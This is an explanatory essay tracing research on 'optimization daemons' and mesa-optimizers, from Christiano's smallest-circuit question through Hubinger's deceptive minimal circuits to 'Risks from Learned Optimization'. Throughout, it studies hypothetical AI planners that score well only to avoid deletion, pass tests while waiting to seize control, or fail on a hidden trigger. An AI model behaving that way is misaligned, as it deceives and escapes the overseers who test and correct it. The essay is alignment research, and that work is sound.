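Even the commenter who expected daemons at every level thought it quite unlikely that defending against them would take enough resources to create an unrecoverable problem, even if the resources needed grew with the logarithm of complexity. Such growth would, however, rule out any proof that an AI with human goals could remain as efficient as its rivals at every size. Christiano had earlier given a practical reason for wanting such a proof. People can easily persuade themselves that a safe method is 10 percent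 as effective as another when it is really 0.0001 percent as effective, and he thought a strict standard would protect them from this mistake.

### Minds that might have no daemons

Another commenter doubted that a well-constructed mind would develop sophisticated daemons at all, since many powerful optimization algorithms don't seem to create further optimizers. The parts of the human brain that process vision, for example, don't appear to attempt a takeover. The commenter considered it pure speculation, and perhaps a misuse of the word, to attribute some psychological disorders to daemons, and thought it would be silly to call an optical illusion one. The comment uses the term "mesa-optimizers", so it must date from 2019 or later.

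The example of vision supports a limited version of this objection. A subsystem can make errors without having goals, as in an optical illusion. In Taylor's tree, every part is a subagent with a goal that can become corrupted, which may exaggerate the danger if most of an efficient agent consists of parts that don't plan. If the firm's scheduling agent had a component that recognizes road signs, a fault in it would lead to misread signs rather than a rival plan.

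But visual processing is also a narrow task, and Taylor was concerned with agents that delegate planning. The human brain is not maximally efficient either, so it might avoid daemons by giving up some performance. If nobody sees a takeover, this could mean there are no daemons or that something keeps them under control. Similarly, most whales don't die of cancer, partly because their bodies use resources to prevent it.

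## Whether the smallest circuit can be a daemon, 2018

Taylor expected the most efficient agents to have daemons, but efficient agents are hard to reason about exactly. In May 2018 Christiano posed a narrower problem in *Open question*. He asked whether a circuit that does one job with as few parts as possible could be a daemon, and suspected that it couldn't.

He began with someone who searches for an algorithm that has predicted well so far and uses it to make new predictions. The search may find a consequentialist that predicts well because it has realized that only good predictors survive. Under different conditions, it may no longer have that reason to predict well and may give whatever answers serve its own goal.

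### Circuits and their size

A boolean circuit is a network of simple parts called gates, which work on ones and zeros. An AND gate outputs 1 if both of its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate turns 1 into 0 and 0 into 1. Signals never loop back, so each gate computes its output once per run. A circuit's size is the number of gates in it.

Suppose a delivery van needs a warning light that comes on when exactly one of its two rear doors is open. The obvious circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates checks for "left open and right not open" or "right open and left not open", which takes five gates. Checking for "at least one open, and not both" takes only four. No circuit of three such gates works, so four is the smallest size.

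Christiano's own example was the smallest circuit that predicts his behavior to some level of accuracy. Nobody could build this circuit, because nobody knows an efficient way to find the smallest circuit even for a small task with a complete table of right answers. He asked only what such a circuit would be like.

A circuit's size limits how much computation it can do, because every step needs its own gates, whereas a short computer program can repeat a loop a trillion times. Christiano was already "pretty convinced" that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized method of prediction that weighs every program consistent with the data and gives shorter programs more weight. He blamed "too much compute", since that method favors short programs however long they run. The smallest circuit for a task, by contrast, does as little computation as the task allows.

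Christiano also wrote of the "fastest" way to solve a problem, which isn't quite the same as the smallest circuit, because gates can work in parallel and a large circuit may finish sooner than a small one. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive*, a 2022 post, distinguishes between preferences for few gates, for shallow circuits and for programs that stop after few steps. An argument about one of these preferences may not apply to the others.

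A daemon also needs some freedom in its answers. The door light has only four possible inputs, and a circuit that is right on all four can't misbehave, whatever goes on inside it. The risk arises when the circuit must handle inputs that nobody tested, when the standard of accuracy allows some errors, or when several answers are equally good. One commenter described a program that finds a travelling salesman's shortest route by trying them all. It could try the routes that begin with a favored city first, and would then return one of those whenever it tied for shortest, without using extra gates.

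### Why skipping the reasoning saves gates

Christiano's intuition is easiest to follow as a proof by contradiction. Suppose that the smallest circuit for some prediction task is a daemon. On each run:

1. It considers whether predicting well would serve its own goal.
2. On every tested input it concludes that it would, since otherwise it would have failed the test.
3. It works out the prediction and outputs it.

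Replacing the gates that do the first step with the fixed answer "yes" gives a circuit with fewer gates that makes the same predictions on the tested inputs, so the original wasn't the smallest. If prediction took a million gates and deliberation 20,000, the new circuit would be about 2 percent smaller. It would also be safer, because it could never decide not to predict well.

In Christiano's version of this intuition, the daemon has to do work to find the answer, and the gates that do this work form a smaller circuit inside the whole. This resembles Taylor's suggestion that an agent could learn whatever its subagents know. Taylor's agent had to extract that knowledge, but this case is easier because the smaller circuit only has to exist, even if nobody could find it.

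The argument covers only a daemon that predicts well as a means to something else, as Christiano agreed after a comment by Wei Dai. The planner that minimized the van's idling had no step for deciding whether to be punctual, so there would be no such step to remove.

### Why he asked

Christiano didn't think the question mattered much in itself, because almost every realistic way of training an AI strongly favors simplicity, not just efficiency. He mentioned weight sharing, in which a neural network uses the same adjustable numbers in many places. A network that looks for edges in a picture might apply the same nine numbers at 10,000 positions. That keeps its description short, but it still has to do 90,000 multiplications.

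But he saw deep similarities between this question and more important ones, and he expected that work on it would produce useful concepts. He thought it was a good place to start because people had unusually strong intuitions about it. He also wanted a strong argument that someone had solved alignment, not just a method that seemed to work. He didn't know whether daemons were a real problem, and because he wanted such an argument, that uncertainty was itself a concern.

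He would have welcomed a proof that the smallest circuit is never a daemon, but he thought it would be even more interesting to find that it can be one. Failing either, he would have welcomed an argument that captures why people worry about daemons and clearly doesn't apply to the smallest circuit. Such an argument wouldn't settle whether the smallest circuit can be a daemon, but it would remove the known reason for concern.

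### What stood in the way of a proof

Christiano wrote that the "most serious difficulty" was that nobody knew exactly what the question meant. He had no precise definition of a daemon or of optimization. He expected better definitions to come out of the work rather than precede it, and recommended that people "define things so that you can prove the theorem".

He also thought that a theorem would have to assume a "generic" problem, which rules out tasks with a consequentialist built into them. To show why, another commenter described a circuit that must take any program and display the first 10¹⁰⁰ steps of its run. If someone gives it a program that simulates a human being, even the smallest circuit for the job will contain a consequentialist while running it, because the task requires one. Nobody found a satisfactory definition of "generic", and without one it is hard to tell a real counterexample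 from a task that the theorem was never meant to cover.

The other difficulty concerned the method of proof. The natural approach is to give a procedure that takes any daemon and removes the gates it uses to deliberate, leaving a smaller circuit that still solves the problem. No efficient procedure can do this if the daemon has been cryptographically obfuscated, which means rewritten so that it behaves as before but nobody can make out how it works. Christiano concluded that this ruled out most of the obvious strategies.

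Several readers thought Christiano was asking for too much. One pointed out that the recipe doesn't have to be efficient, because the claim is only that a smaller circuit exists. That is correct, and Christiano had ruled out only efficient recipes. With unlimited time, anyone could search every circuit smaller than a given daemon. But a proof that covers all daemons still has to show that the search would always find one that works.

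Another reader asked whether every obfuscated circuit has a plain counterpart that is no larger. This is plausible, since obfuscation normally adds gates, and it suggests that a deliberately scrambled daemon would rarely be the smallest circuit. The argument doesn't cover circuits that are tangled because they are small. Deliberating and predicting both require some knowledge of the world, and a circuit with no unnecessary gates would use the same gates for both. Removing the deliberation would then save only the gates that did nothing else, and a proof that the smallest circuit is never a daemon would have to show that such gates always exist.

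### Three proposed counterexamples

Other commenters tried to describe smallest circuits that are daemons. In one proposal, a player trains a circuit to predict an opponent's moves in a series of games. If the opponent plans ahead, the circuit may have to plan as well, in which case it would contain an agent working against the player.

The commenter anticipated the objection that the player had asked for a model of an adversary and got one, and changed the example to address it. In the new version, the opponent knows that the later games will differ from the training games. During training, it plays like a different agent that searches for a strategy whose best reply is as easy as possible to exploit. The circuit learns to predict that agent. The player uses the best reply and wins the training games, but loses the later games because the opponent is ready to exploit it.

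This shows that a smallest circuit could contain a search directed against its user. But the search is there because the opponent does the same search, so a theorem about generic problems would not cover this case. The circuit also may not need the search. If a single bait strategy worked in all the training games, a smaller circuit could store that strategy and leave out the search that found it, which is the saving Christiano had described. The player would still lose the later games to the opponent, but no daemon would be involved.

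The second counterexample tested a possible definition, that a circuit contains a daemon if it optimizes more than its task requires. Suppose the task is to predict a powerful agent whose output is replaced by something random 5 percent of the time. A circuit can't predict the random outputs without memorizing them, which would take many extra gates. The smallest circuit that is right about 95 percent of the time therefore leaves out the noise and does what the agent would have done without it.

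If the agent played chess, it would complete a 40-move game without a random move only about 13 percent of the time. The circuit would never move randomly, so it would play better than the player it was built to predict, and by the proposed definition it would contain a daemon.

One reader doubted this example, because a good enough prediction should match how well the noisy player does, and a weaker agent could do that with less computation. Christiano answered that "predict well" means guessing each output with a high enough probability, and the example works on that reading. The example is a counterexample to the definition but not to his intuition, because the circuit has the same goal as the agent it copies and no hidden reason for predicting well.

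The third counterexample comes closest to the kind of daemon Christiano had in mind. A circuit has to predict what he would say about a question after thinking for *n* steps, for any *n* up to a limit *k*. One design has a chain of *k* parts, each simulating one step of his thinking, and a selector that picks his answer after step *n*. Without the selector, the circuit is smaller but always gives his answer after step *k*.

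This makes no difference as long as he reaches an answer by step *n* and sticks to it. Christiano could resolve to do that on any question that might be part of a test. On a question he recognized as real, his simulated self could use the spare steps to work out a different answer that served his own purposes.

Someone objected that a circuit with a single step would then do equally well. If further thought never changes Christiano's answer on the tests, the other steps only add gates, so the smallest circuit won't include them. This refutes the simplest version of the example. In a stronger version, Christiano would know how long he has to think and give better answers when he has longer. The circuit would then need all *k* steps for the longest cases and would have more steps than it needs for the others.

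Even in this version, a smaller circuit might leave out whatever part of Christiano recognizes tests. The commenter who proposed the example raised this problem and replied that if Christiano's mind is a neural network, that part may be impossible to separate from the rest. On test questions, its effects would look like noise. Nobody showed whether the part could be removed. The task also involves predicting a person, so it isn't generic in Christiano's sense, but it suggests how a daemon could exist despite his argument. If a circuit has to simulate an agent for some inputs but not others, the agent is still present for the others, with nothing it needs to do.

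### A small circuit that learns

Evan Hubinger worked on the question at OpenAI, with Christiano as a mentor. In *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), he argued that the smallest circuit for a task could contain no wasteful reasoning and still produce a daemon, because it might perform the task by running its own learning process.

Hubinger was interested in whether developers could prevent deception by penalizing computation. An AI that behaves well only during training has to keep checking whether training is over, which takes computation that a consistently well-behaved AI doesn't need. If the penalty is large enough, training should therefore favor the consistently well-behaved AI. By "deceptive" he meant any malign failure on some input, whether or not the system was pretending beforehand.

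Suppose the delivery firm begins to sell schedules to other businesses. It wants a circuit that takes any customer's records from last year and orders for today, and outputs a schedule for today. The circuit can't store a scheduler for every possible customer because there are too many. Instead, the smallest circuit might search on every run for a scheduler that does well on the customer's records, then apply it to today's orders.

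Every gate in this circuit is needed, but the scheduler it finds need not be small or efficient. In Hubinger's terms, the fastest search does not produce the fastest model. Searching for the smallest scheduler would take much longer and so require many more gates. The circuit instead uses one that is easy to find, which for some customer may be a planner with the wrong goal.

His argument has two assumptions:

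1. For some set of natural tasks, the smallest circuit that reaches a given average score works by learning. It searches for a policy, meaning a rule for choosing actions, and then runs it.
2. On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a deceptive policy.

He then combined the tasks into one. The combined task starts by picking one of the original *N* tasks at random, with equal chances, and from there it is identical to the one it picked. Let V₁(π) be the total reward that a policy π can expect on the first task, and so on for the others. Its expected reward on the combined task is

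V(π) = [V₁(π) + V₂(π) + … + V_N(π)] ÷ N

This is the average over the whole set, so a circuit reaches the required average on the set exactly when it reaches the same score on the combined task. The same circuit is therefore the smallest for both. By the second assumption, that circuit is deceptive on one of the original tasks, so the combined task is a single task whose smallest circuit is deceptive.

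The proof is correct, but it shows only that a deceptive smallest circuit for a set of tasks is also a deceptive smallest circuit for a single task. A commenter noticed that it never uses any property of deception, so another trait could be substituted, and that it doesn't depend on the circuit learning. Hubinger agreed that the result could be more general and explained that he had included learning to make the assumptions believable.

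The first assumption drew the most criticism. One reader asked why the circuit would learn a good policy when it could have the policy built in. People use machine learning because they don't know how to directly write a program that recognizes images, but the smallest circuit doesn't depend on what people know how to write. If a demand for efficiency removes deceptive reasoning, it should also remove the search and leave only its result.

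Hubinger had partly answered this in a footnote about lookup tables, which list the right response to each problem. He thought the smallest circuit would probably be a table if there were few problems. But a table, unlike a learning procedure, grows with every problem. If each entry took 1,000 gates and a learning procedure took ten million, the table would be larger once there were more than 10,000 problems.

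He gave the example of finding the lowest point of any bowl-shaped function, and said he would be surprised if anything were faster than gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a step downhill. The reader accepted that a table would lose over an unlimited range of inputs, but still expected the best solution to be a collection of very good rules of thumb rather than a general search. The example makes it plausible that an efficient circuit would search, but it doesn't settle the question, because this search looks for a number, which can't have goals. Hubinger's argument needs a search through policies, some of which can plan.

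Later writers disagreed about how much Hubinger had shown. *Getting up to Speed on the Speed Prior in 2022* used his argument against the hope that a sharp penalty on computation would "squeeze out" deception, arguing that large models with varied enough tasks would become learners even under such a penalty. *The Speed + Simplicity Prior is probably anti-deceptive* did not fully accept the proof. Hubinger claimed only that penalizing computation can't be the whole solution, though it might be part of one. The safety of the outer search doesn't carry over to searches inside the circuit, and he left open how developers might make it carry over.

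Christiano later called the argument "a reasonably convincing negative answer" to his question, because a smallest circuit may learn internally and so generate deceptive optimizers. But in Hubinger's example, the harm comes from a second search that doesn't select for small circuits. Christiano left open the narrower question of whether the search for the smallest circuit could itself ever be responsible for deception, or is always an "innocent bystander".

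The answer would matter in practice if developers could prevent deception by penalizing computation and still produce competitive systems. Christiano imagined using a search made safe in this way to produce a model that makes long-range forecasts. The model might run an unsafe search of its own, find a predictor that does well on a small set of examples, and pass on that predictor's forecast. A person judging the forecast can't wait decades to see whether it comes true, so the best evidence is how the model arrived at it.

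If the judge understands why safe searches are better, the judge will trust a forecast more when it comes from a predictor that the model found safely. Training on the judge's ratings would then push the model to use safe searches internally too. Christiano said it was "totally unclear" whether penalties on computation could work this way at every level, but he didn't think Hubinger's counterexample should scare people away from trying.

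## How other researchers used and doubted the idea, 2016 to 2018

Christiano thought daemons were a problem for Solomonoff induction because it allows too much computation. In a comment on Christiano's *Open question*, a post about the smallest circuit for a task, Wei Dai pointed out that human evolution seems to have the reverse problem. Early humans who wanted only to spread their genes would not have had the brainpower to work out how. Natural selection instead produced people who wanted things that usually led to more descendants, such as tasty food, friends and allies.

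Dai suggested that a circuit with as few gates as possible might take the same shortcut of wanting food directly, which requires less computation than working out at every meal how eating will help one's genes. Such a circuit would be a daemon because it would pursue the same goals even where they did nothing for reproduction. Christiano agreed, and in response divided daemons into upstream and downstream ones.

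### Upstream and downstream daemons

An upstream daemon directly pursues something that leads to a high score under the conditions in which the search selects it. The planner that minimizes the van's idling is an example, because less idling was associated with fewer late parcels in last year's orders. Humans, as Dai described them, are another example.

A downstream daemon pursues something that a high score leads to. Suppose the delivery firm's search finds a planner that wants to control as many computers as it can. The planner works out that the firm would delete it for making parcels late, and that it could then no longer control any computers, so it produces excellent schedules. A planner with nearly any final goal could reason this way, because survival is a convergent instrumental goal.

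Testing on a wider range of cases works well against upstream daemons. The planner that minimizes idling has no incentive to hide its behavior, so in testing it will send the van at noon to a customer who is home only after three. If one day in 200 includes such a customer, 1,000 randomly chosen test days will include at least one such day with more than 99 percent probability. The firm can then add such days to the search and select a different planner.

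The planner that wants computers would pass all 1,000 tests, because it schedules well whenever a bad schedule would get it deleted. Christiano described a downstream daemon as an adversary looking for the first chance to defect without anyone noticing. The relevant change in conditions is that the daemon becomes powerful enough to seize control. A test that pretends to offer it control works only if the daemon believes the offer.

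Christiano had usually thought upstream daemons were much more likely than downstream ones but much easier to deal with. One reader didn't see why an upstream daemon's goal would have to be relatively benign. It doesn't have to be for the daemon to be easier to deal with, because its mistakes are visible. For example, people would notice if a planner kept a van on the ring road all day. Christiano also hoped that a roughly corrigible AI would tend to become more corrigible, and that developers could retrain it often enough that it never faced a very large change in conditions.

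He didn't think the distinction was clean, since a real daemon could be a complicated mixture. He wondered whether it would be better to focus on the treacherous turn, in which an AI behaves well while it is weak and stops once it is strong enough.

### How an upstream daemon might become a downstream one

Dai found it interesting that MIRI seemed much more concerned about upstream daemons, and said that Arbital's page discussed only those. Christiano answered that people, including those at MIRI, normally describe daemons as starting out upstream and becoming downstream as they improve. He found it hard to see why anyone would be so pessimistic about testing on a wider range of cases if daemons stayed upstream.

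Yudkowsky's RAM example fits both views. The daemon's goal merely correlated with available memory in the past, which makes the daemon upstream. But it also takes over the AGI suddenly, as a downstream daemon might after waiting for its chance. Yudkowsky did not describe it as waiting.

Dai gave another reason for pessimism. Developers may learn from a wider test that their AI has the wrong goal but still not know what to do next, and a less careful project may take the lead while they try to work it out.

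One commenter disliked talk of upstream daemons becoming downstream because it suggests that the daemon's goal changes. The commenter thought the goal stays the same, but pursuing it harder eventually stops producing a high score. Someone else proposed a sequence in which the goal also stays the same, but the daemon's reason for scoring well changes. In the delivery firm example, the search would select the planner that minimizes idling because that planner does well on last year's orders. The planner would then learn that the firm wants punctuality and would delete a program with any other goal. It would start scheduling for punctuality, pass every further test, and go back to minimizing idling once the firm relied on it.

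This would also help explain how a search could find a downstream daemon. Such a daemon has to know what the search rewards before it can aim for that reward, and a planner that starts upstream can survive while it finds out. But the planner would have to learn about its own situation while the search was still testing the planner. The commenter who proposed the sequence called their model of how daemons work "extremely lacking".

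Another commenter doubted that the distinction mattered much and described a daemon that misbehaves under ordinary conditions. Suppose the best system without a daemon gets 97 percent of its answers right, and a daemon could get 99 percent right. The daemon could settle for 98 percent, still beat its rivals, and use the other 1 percent for its own purposes. Someone replied that a downstream daemon would do better to get 99 percent right until it saw a chance to gain much more by failing. Competition from other daemons might also keep it at 99 percent, because 98 percent would no longer be enough to survive.

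### Worst-case performance

Christiano was already considering daemons in his research plans by then. In a post of 1 February 2018, he discussed how to ensure that an AI never fails too badly, even on rare or unfamiliar inputs. He called the difficulty of doing this one of the most likely reasons that "prosaic" alignment, which means aligning AI built with roughly current methods, might prove impossible. He said that impossibility would also require an "unlucky empirical situation", and he linked those words to Arbital's page on daemons.

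Christiano was mainly concerned with malign failures, in which a system uses its intelligence to do something actively bad. One way to look for them is adversarial training, in which a second AI searches for inputs that make the first one fail, and developers train the first on those inputs. Christiano worried that the search would always miss something. In his example, finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds, so a year of searching would reach the 24th failure, and doubling the time would add only one more.

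Christiano also discussed verification, which means proving that no input makes the system behave badly. This requires an exact description of bad behavior, which nobody has. He suggested that developers might use a trusted model of a human overseer as the description. The model could be slow because it would not have to run once the system was in use.

His remaining suggestion was to look inside the system. He imagined aliens who simulate human evolution to train a mathematician, then take some humans out of the simulation and give them alien mathematics to solve. The humans solve every problem, so the aliens might conclude from their behavior that they always will. If the aliens looked inside the humans' heads, they might discover that the humans are cooperating only because they expect to die otherwise, and would behave very differently if they saw a way to escape. These humans are downstream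 daemons, although Christiano introduced that term only later, in his exchange with Dai.

The example also shows why Christiano thought malign failures might be easier to detect than mistakes caused by incompetence. Training makes a part of a system intelligent only if that part does something during training. The intelligence behind a malign failure must therefore already be at work on the training data, where people can study it. Christiano warned that this argument was extremely subtle and easy to get wrong, and that repeatedly training away the failures people can understand might leave only the ones they can't. He thought developers with any doubts about their methods should treat even one potential catastrophic failure as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

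One reader found the techniques worthwhile but saw no reason to expect guarantees from them. An adversary has to find every way a system could fail, because one missed failure is enough to cause a catastrophe. The reader thought that inspecting the inside of a system would make it safer, but that nobody could show that inspection would reveal every failure in a form people understand.

A few months later, Christiano gave Dai a harder example, a system that kills everyone if it receives a signed edict from the pope. Testers can't produce the input that triggers the failure, because a signature is easy to check but hard to forge. Christiano thought the most likely solution was to find the part of the system that checks the signature and see what would happen if the check succeeded.

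Dai replied that Christiano had presented frequent retraining and worst-case techniques as separate approaches, but now seemed to need both. If developers could guarantee good behavior on every input, they would not have to keep retraining the AI to keep it safe. If they could guarantee it only on some inputs, the AI would have to predict which inputs its successor would face, which is difficult in a world with other agents, some of them hostile.

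### A prize for finding fatal problems

In *Prize for probable problems* (2018), Christiano offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his preferred approach to alignment, iterated amplification, was doomed. In this approach, a person first answers questions with the help of AI assistants. A new AI learns to imitate the person and assistants working together, and copies of it become the assistants in the next round.

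One possible dealbreaker Christiano listed was that guaranteeing safety in the worst case might be impossible. He added that he was happy to grant, for the time being, that daemons would be catastrophic if nobody could train robust models. Entrants therefore had to show that robust training would fail, and gained little by arguing that daemons were dangerous.

One commenter, who was not competing for the prize, came close to this by arguing that alignment depends heavily on what an AI does in extreme situations. Those situations are hard to test, so even the first round of training might not preserve alignment. Christiano answered that the AI mainly had to remain corrigible in those situations. That depended partly on his worst-case techniques, which he suspected could work, though he was far from certain.

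The winning entries were mostly about other problems. Dai received $5,000 for points about how hard it is to learn corrigibility in small pieces, and another entrant received $2,000 for explaining a constraint on the design. The $3,000 entry was about a plan to divide each question among many workers so that none sees enough text to be manipulated. The entrant argued that such a system could easily become Turing-complete, so that the right input could make the whole system run any program. Yudkowsky had wanted searches to avoid Turing-complete candidates, and the entry suggests that Turing-completeness is hard to prevent.

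### Gloor on futures with much suffering

Lukas Gloor used the idea for a different purpose in *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* (2018). He was writing for people whose main moral concern is preventing bad things, above all suffering, and asked which efforts to improve the long-term future they should support.

Early discussions of advanced AI were mostly about one system with a single goal deciding the future. Gloor thought people should also consider futures in which goals become harder to preserve as AI systems become more capable. In Gloor's original wording, "unstable goal functions taking turns over the steering wheel" might then control the future. The July 2021 version of *Cause prioritization for downside-focused value systems* refers to unstable motivations inside one agent, or coalitions of several agents.

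This mattered to Gloor because futures with no single AI in control might be especially likely to contain large numbers of programs that can suffer. An agent surrounded by other intelligent agents has to keep modeling them and react quickly, and he thought these abilities could plausibly be relevant to sentience.

Gloor introduced the possibility with "perhaps" and did not explain why goals would become harder to preserve. Taylor's tree of subagents is one possible explanation, since a larger agent has more levels at which a goal can become corrupted. Gloor's main conclusion, that alignment work is probably good by these values, doesn't depend on this possibility. He reached it mainly because an AI that cared about suffering would accept some loss of efficiency to avoid causing it.

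### Whether "daemon" is too loose a label

One commenter on *Open question* thought the idea of daemons was useful mainly as a hint about where to look for problems, and didn't regard daemons as a problem in themselves. The commenter compared it to code injection, an attack in which someone enters instructions where a program expects ordinary data, such as a name, and the program runs them. The term covers a cluster of weaknesses and, as far as the commenter knew, has no deep theory behind it. Programmers guard against the types they can think of. A company that called its software immune to code injection would sound like it was selling snake oil, and might discourage researchers from looking for new types.

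The commenter therefore recommended collecting cases in which daemons cause trouble and leaving proofs until last. The commenter also thought people could tackle the problem more efficiently in an actual AGI design.

Christiano replied that he had already given one case, Solomonoff induction, and was now asking about a very similar algorithm. As far as he could tell, any learning algorithm might plausibly have daemons, so it was natural to look for one that didn't. He thought his post was already about a particular design, at least implicitly, and didn't see what he would gain by being more specific.

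The commenter wasn't satisfied with the Solomonoff case. One of the short programs that Solomonoff induction considers might simulate a universe with inhabitants and base its predictions on what happens at certain places in it. If the inhabitants guess this, they can arrange events there to mislead whoever relies on the predictions. The commenter thought that an AGI simulating them in enough detail for this to happen could also read their minds while they plotted. People imagine what others are thinking all the time without worrying that these imagined people will take over their minds.

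Taylor had made much the same suggestion about her aliens in 2017, but soon decided that it wouldn't always work. Solomonoff induction is an ideal that nobody can run, so the commenter also asked for a concrete example of how the problem could occur in neural networks that learn from rewards. That request is harder to answer, and Christiano's reply gives a good reason to want a general solution but no such example.

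The comparison with code injection also has a weakness. A company can usually repair its software after an attack, so it can learn from each new case. Developers might not be able to do that if a daemon has taken control of a powerful AI.

### What MIRI had not published

Dai's view of MIRI's concerns came partly from a Google document called "MIRI notes on alignment difficulty", which he said was mostly about upstream daemons. He complained that people were keeping important AI safety documents private, with no apparent plans to publish them. Another commenter said they could technically share the document but didn't know MIRI's policy on who should see it, and directed Dai to its owner, Rob Bensinger.

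This makes it risky to infer MIRI's position from its public texts. Yudkowsky's page does not describe a daemon that pretends to share the search's goal, but the page is short, and people at MIRI may have discussed such daemons elsewhere. Christiano said they had, but readers outside those discussions had no document in which to check his claim. In November 2018, MIRI wrote publicly about the worry again as part of "subsystem alignment", the problem of keeping an agent's parts from working at cross purposes.

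### How much of this was argument

LessWrong's wiki lists three posts that refer to optimization daemons, all briefly. Gloor wrote one sentence, Christiano's prize announcement includes a concession in brackets, and his post on worst-case performance has a three-word link. In that last post, Christiano argues at length about how to prevent malign failures, but neither he nor Gloor argues in these posts that heavy optimization will produce daemons. Christiano also wrote two of the three, so the list is weak evidence that researchers had independently examined the idea and found it convincing.

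Most of the argument took place in the comments on *Open question*, where Dai and a few others asked what a daemon was and whether testing would catch one. A reviewer on LessWrong later credited the post with leading to the distinction between upstream and downstream daemons, and called that distinction necessary for understanding when and how daemons will arise.

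## From daemons to mesa-optimizers, 2019 to 2026

Before 2019, the main writing on daemons was Arbital's short page, a few posts by Taylor and Christiano, and the comments on those posts. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gave the idea stricter definitions, a long analysis and a new name. MIRI supported the research, and Christiano and Armstrong were among those who commented on drafts.

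### The definition and the new word

Hubinger and colleagues call a system an optimizer if it internally searches through possible outputs, plans or strategies for ones that score high on an objective it explicitly represents. Because this definition depends on how the system works, behavior alone can't show whether something is an optimizer. Neither a bottle cap nor Yudkowsky's Toyota Corolla meets the definition. Yudkowsky's 2008 test was looser, requiring only that thinking about a thing's goals make it easier to predict. A large collection of good rules of thumb might pass that test without doing any search.

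A form of gradient descent usually trains a neural network by repeatedly adjusting its parameters to improve its score. In the new vocabulary, this training process is the base optimizer, and the score it improves is the base objective. If the trained network is also an optimizer, it is a mesa-optimizer, and what it optimizes for is its mesa-objective. "Mesa" comes from Greek and serves here as the opposite of "meta", because a mesa-optimizer sits one level below the base optimizer and a meta-optimizer sits one level above it.

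Hubinger and colleagues explain in a footnote that they dropped "daemon" because the word came out of discussions about evolution and human nature, which gave it "anthropomorphic connotations", and because they thought the framework around it could mislead people.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" kept most of the earlier argument about daemons. Natural selection is still the main example, though the paper calls it only an evocative analogy and, to some extent, an existence proof. Training still judges a network by its outputs, so programmers can choose the base objective but not the mesa-objective. Inner alignment is the problem of getting the two to match. Dai remembered hearing about this problem at a MIRI workshop.

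Christiano's upstream and downstream daemons also have close counterparts in the paper, which uses cleaning robots as examples. The upstream daemon corresponds to a robot whose objective is to sweep dusty floors as often as possible. This leaves the floors clean during training, but if the robot later gets the chance, it will scatter the dust and sweep again. The downstream daemon corresponds to a robot whose objective is to get dust into its vacuum cleaner. It cleans the floor to do so, but may later vacuum up the soil in a potted plant.

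A test with a potted plant in the room would expose the robot whose goal is dust, because it doesn't hide that goal. A downstream daemon becomes hard to catch only if it also understands that it is being evaluated during training and scores well for that reason. Hubinger and colleagues named this case deceptive alignment.

"Risks from Learned Optimization" also describes a planner that behaves well because of a mistake. Suppose a robot wants as little stuff as possible to exist, and wrongly believes that cleaning destroys dirt. It will clean well until it learns that the dirt still exists, and then it will become less useful even though its goal hasn't changed.

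### The half that dropped out

Hubinger and colleagues wrote that a mesa-optimizer in deep learning is simply a neural network that runs an optimization process, and they warned readers not to picture it as a subsystem or as "some emergent subagent inside that neural network". They generally assumed that the base optimizer is a straightforward algorithm, not an intelligent agent that decides to create a helper, though they thought some of their points would also apply to such an agent.

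Arbital's page had covered both cases. In its RAM example, an AGI optimizes one of its own systems and then loses control to it. Two of the page's four safety conditions concern what an AI creates. Under the new definition, nothing gets taken over, because the network that training produces is the one that acts.

LessWrong's wiki entry later changed in the same way. An earlier version, visible in the edit history, described the danger as coming from an AGI "exerting optimization pressure". The current entry gives gradient descent as its example of a base optimizer and lists "optimization daemons" as a former name.

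The narrower definition made the idea easier to investigate, because researchers could look for a search process inside a trained network. But the main subject no longer included AIs that run their own searches or build helpers.

### When training favors a planner

Yudkowsky had considered whether optimization pressure was strong enough to produce a daemon. Hubinger and colleagues asked where the pressure goes. They imagined an environment with N kinds of situation, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization to spend, counted in the way Yudkowsky had proposed in 2008. It can spend them on ready-made responses, but then it has to divide them among all N situations. Or it can spend f(x) of them on finding a planner that contributes x bits of its own in whatever situation comes up. The total for each situation is then

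(P − f(x)) ÷ N + x

and they assumed that training arrives at the value of x that makes this total largest.

Suppose the delivery firm's search has 1,000 bits of optimization available, and finding a planner that provides x bits takes x² bits. Both the total and the formula are invented to illustrate the model.

| | 10 kinds of day | 60 kinds of day |
|---|---|---|
| Total for each day without a planner | 100 bits | 16.7 bits |
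| Best value of x | 5 bits | 30 bits |
| Total for each day with that planner | 102.5 bits | 31.7 bits |

A planner hardly improves the total when there are ten kinds of day, but nearly doubles it when there are sixty. The search applies the same pressure in both columns, so we can't tell from the amount of pressure alone whether a search will produce a planner.

Hubinger and colleagues called this a toy model with many questionable assumptions. For example, it assumes that finding a planner takes about as much optimization pressure in a varied environment as in a uniform one. Another difficulty is that gradient descent works by small improvements, and a partly formed planner may perform no better than none, so training can miss a planner that would have scored very well.

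"Risks from Learned Optimization" argues that other features of training should also favor planners. One is a preference for short descriptions, because a method for solving any maze can be shorter than a list of every turn in one long maze. Another is memory, since a network that can store results has more time to compute. Tasks that involve predicting people should also favor planners, because a network that can reason about someone else's planning could use the same machinery to plan.

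A penalty on running time should discourage planners. Hubinger and colleagues conjectured that the smallest circuit for a problem is never a mesa-optimizer, though Hubinger's own argument about circuits that learn makes this doubtful. But the same penalty could make the goals of any remaining planners worse, because a planner under time pressure would do better with a simple substitute for the criterion, much as Dai had said of early humans and food.

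Even without a time penalty, training may not contain enough information to pick out the right goal. In one example, an agent learns to find the door in each maze, and every door in training is red. An agent whose goal is to reach doors gets the same score as one whose goal is to reach red things. They behave differently only when the doors are blue and the maze contains other red objects.

Hubinger and colleagues wrote that the machine learning systems of 2019 did not produce dangerous mesa-optimizers, and that nobody knew whether later systems would.

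### A model with no goals that writes an agent

The 2022 LessWrong post *Optimality is the tiger, and agents are its teeth* also discusses helpers that an AI creates. Armstrong's cases start with an agent that has a goal, while the post starts with a text predictor that has no goals or memories and can do only about ten seconds' worth of human thinking each time it runs.

In the story, a user asks this model for the best way to get lots of paperclips by tomorrow, and it recommends buying them online. When the user asks for a better way, the model writes a short program. The program prompts the model for a list of ideas, then for code to carry out each idea, and runs the code. The program is a crude agent with the goal of getting paperclips, a goal the model itself does not have.

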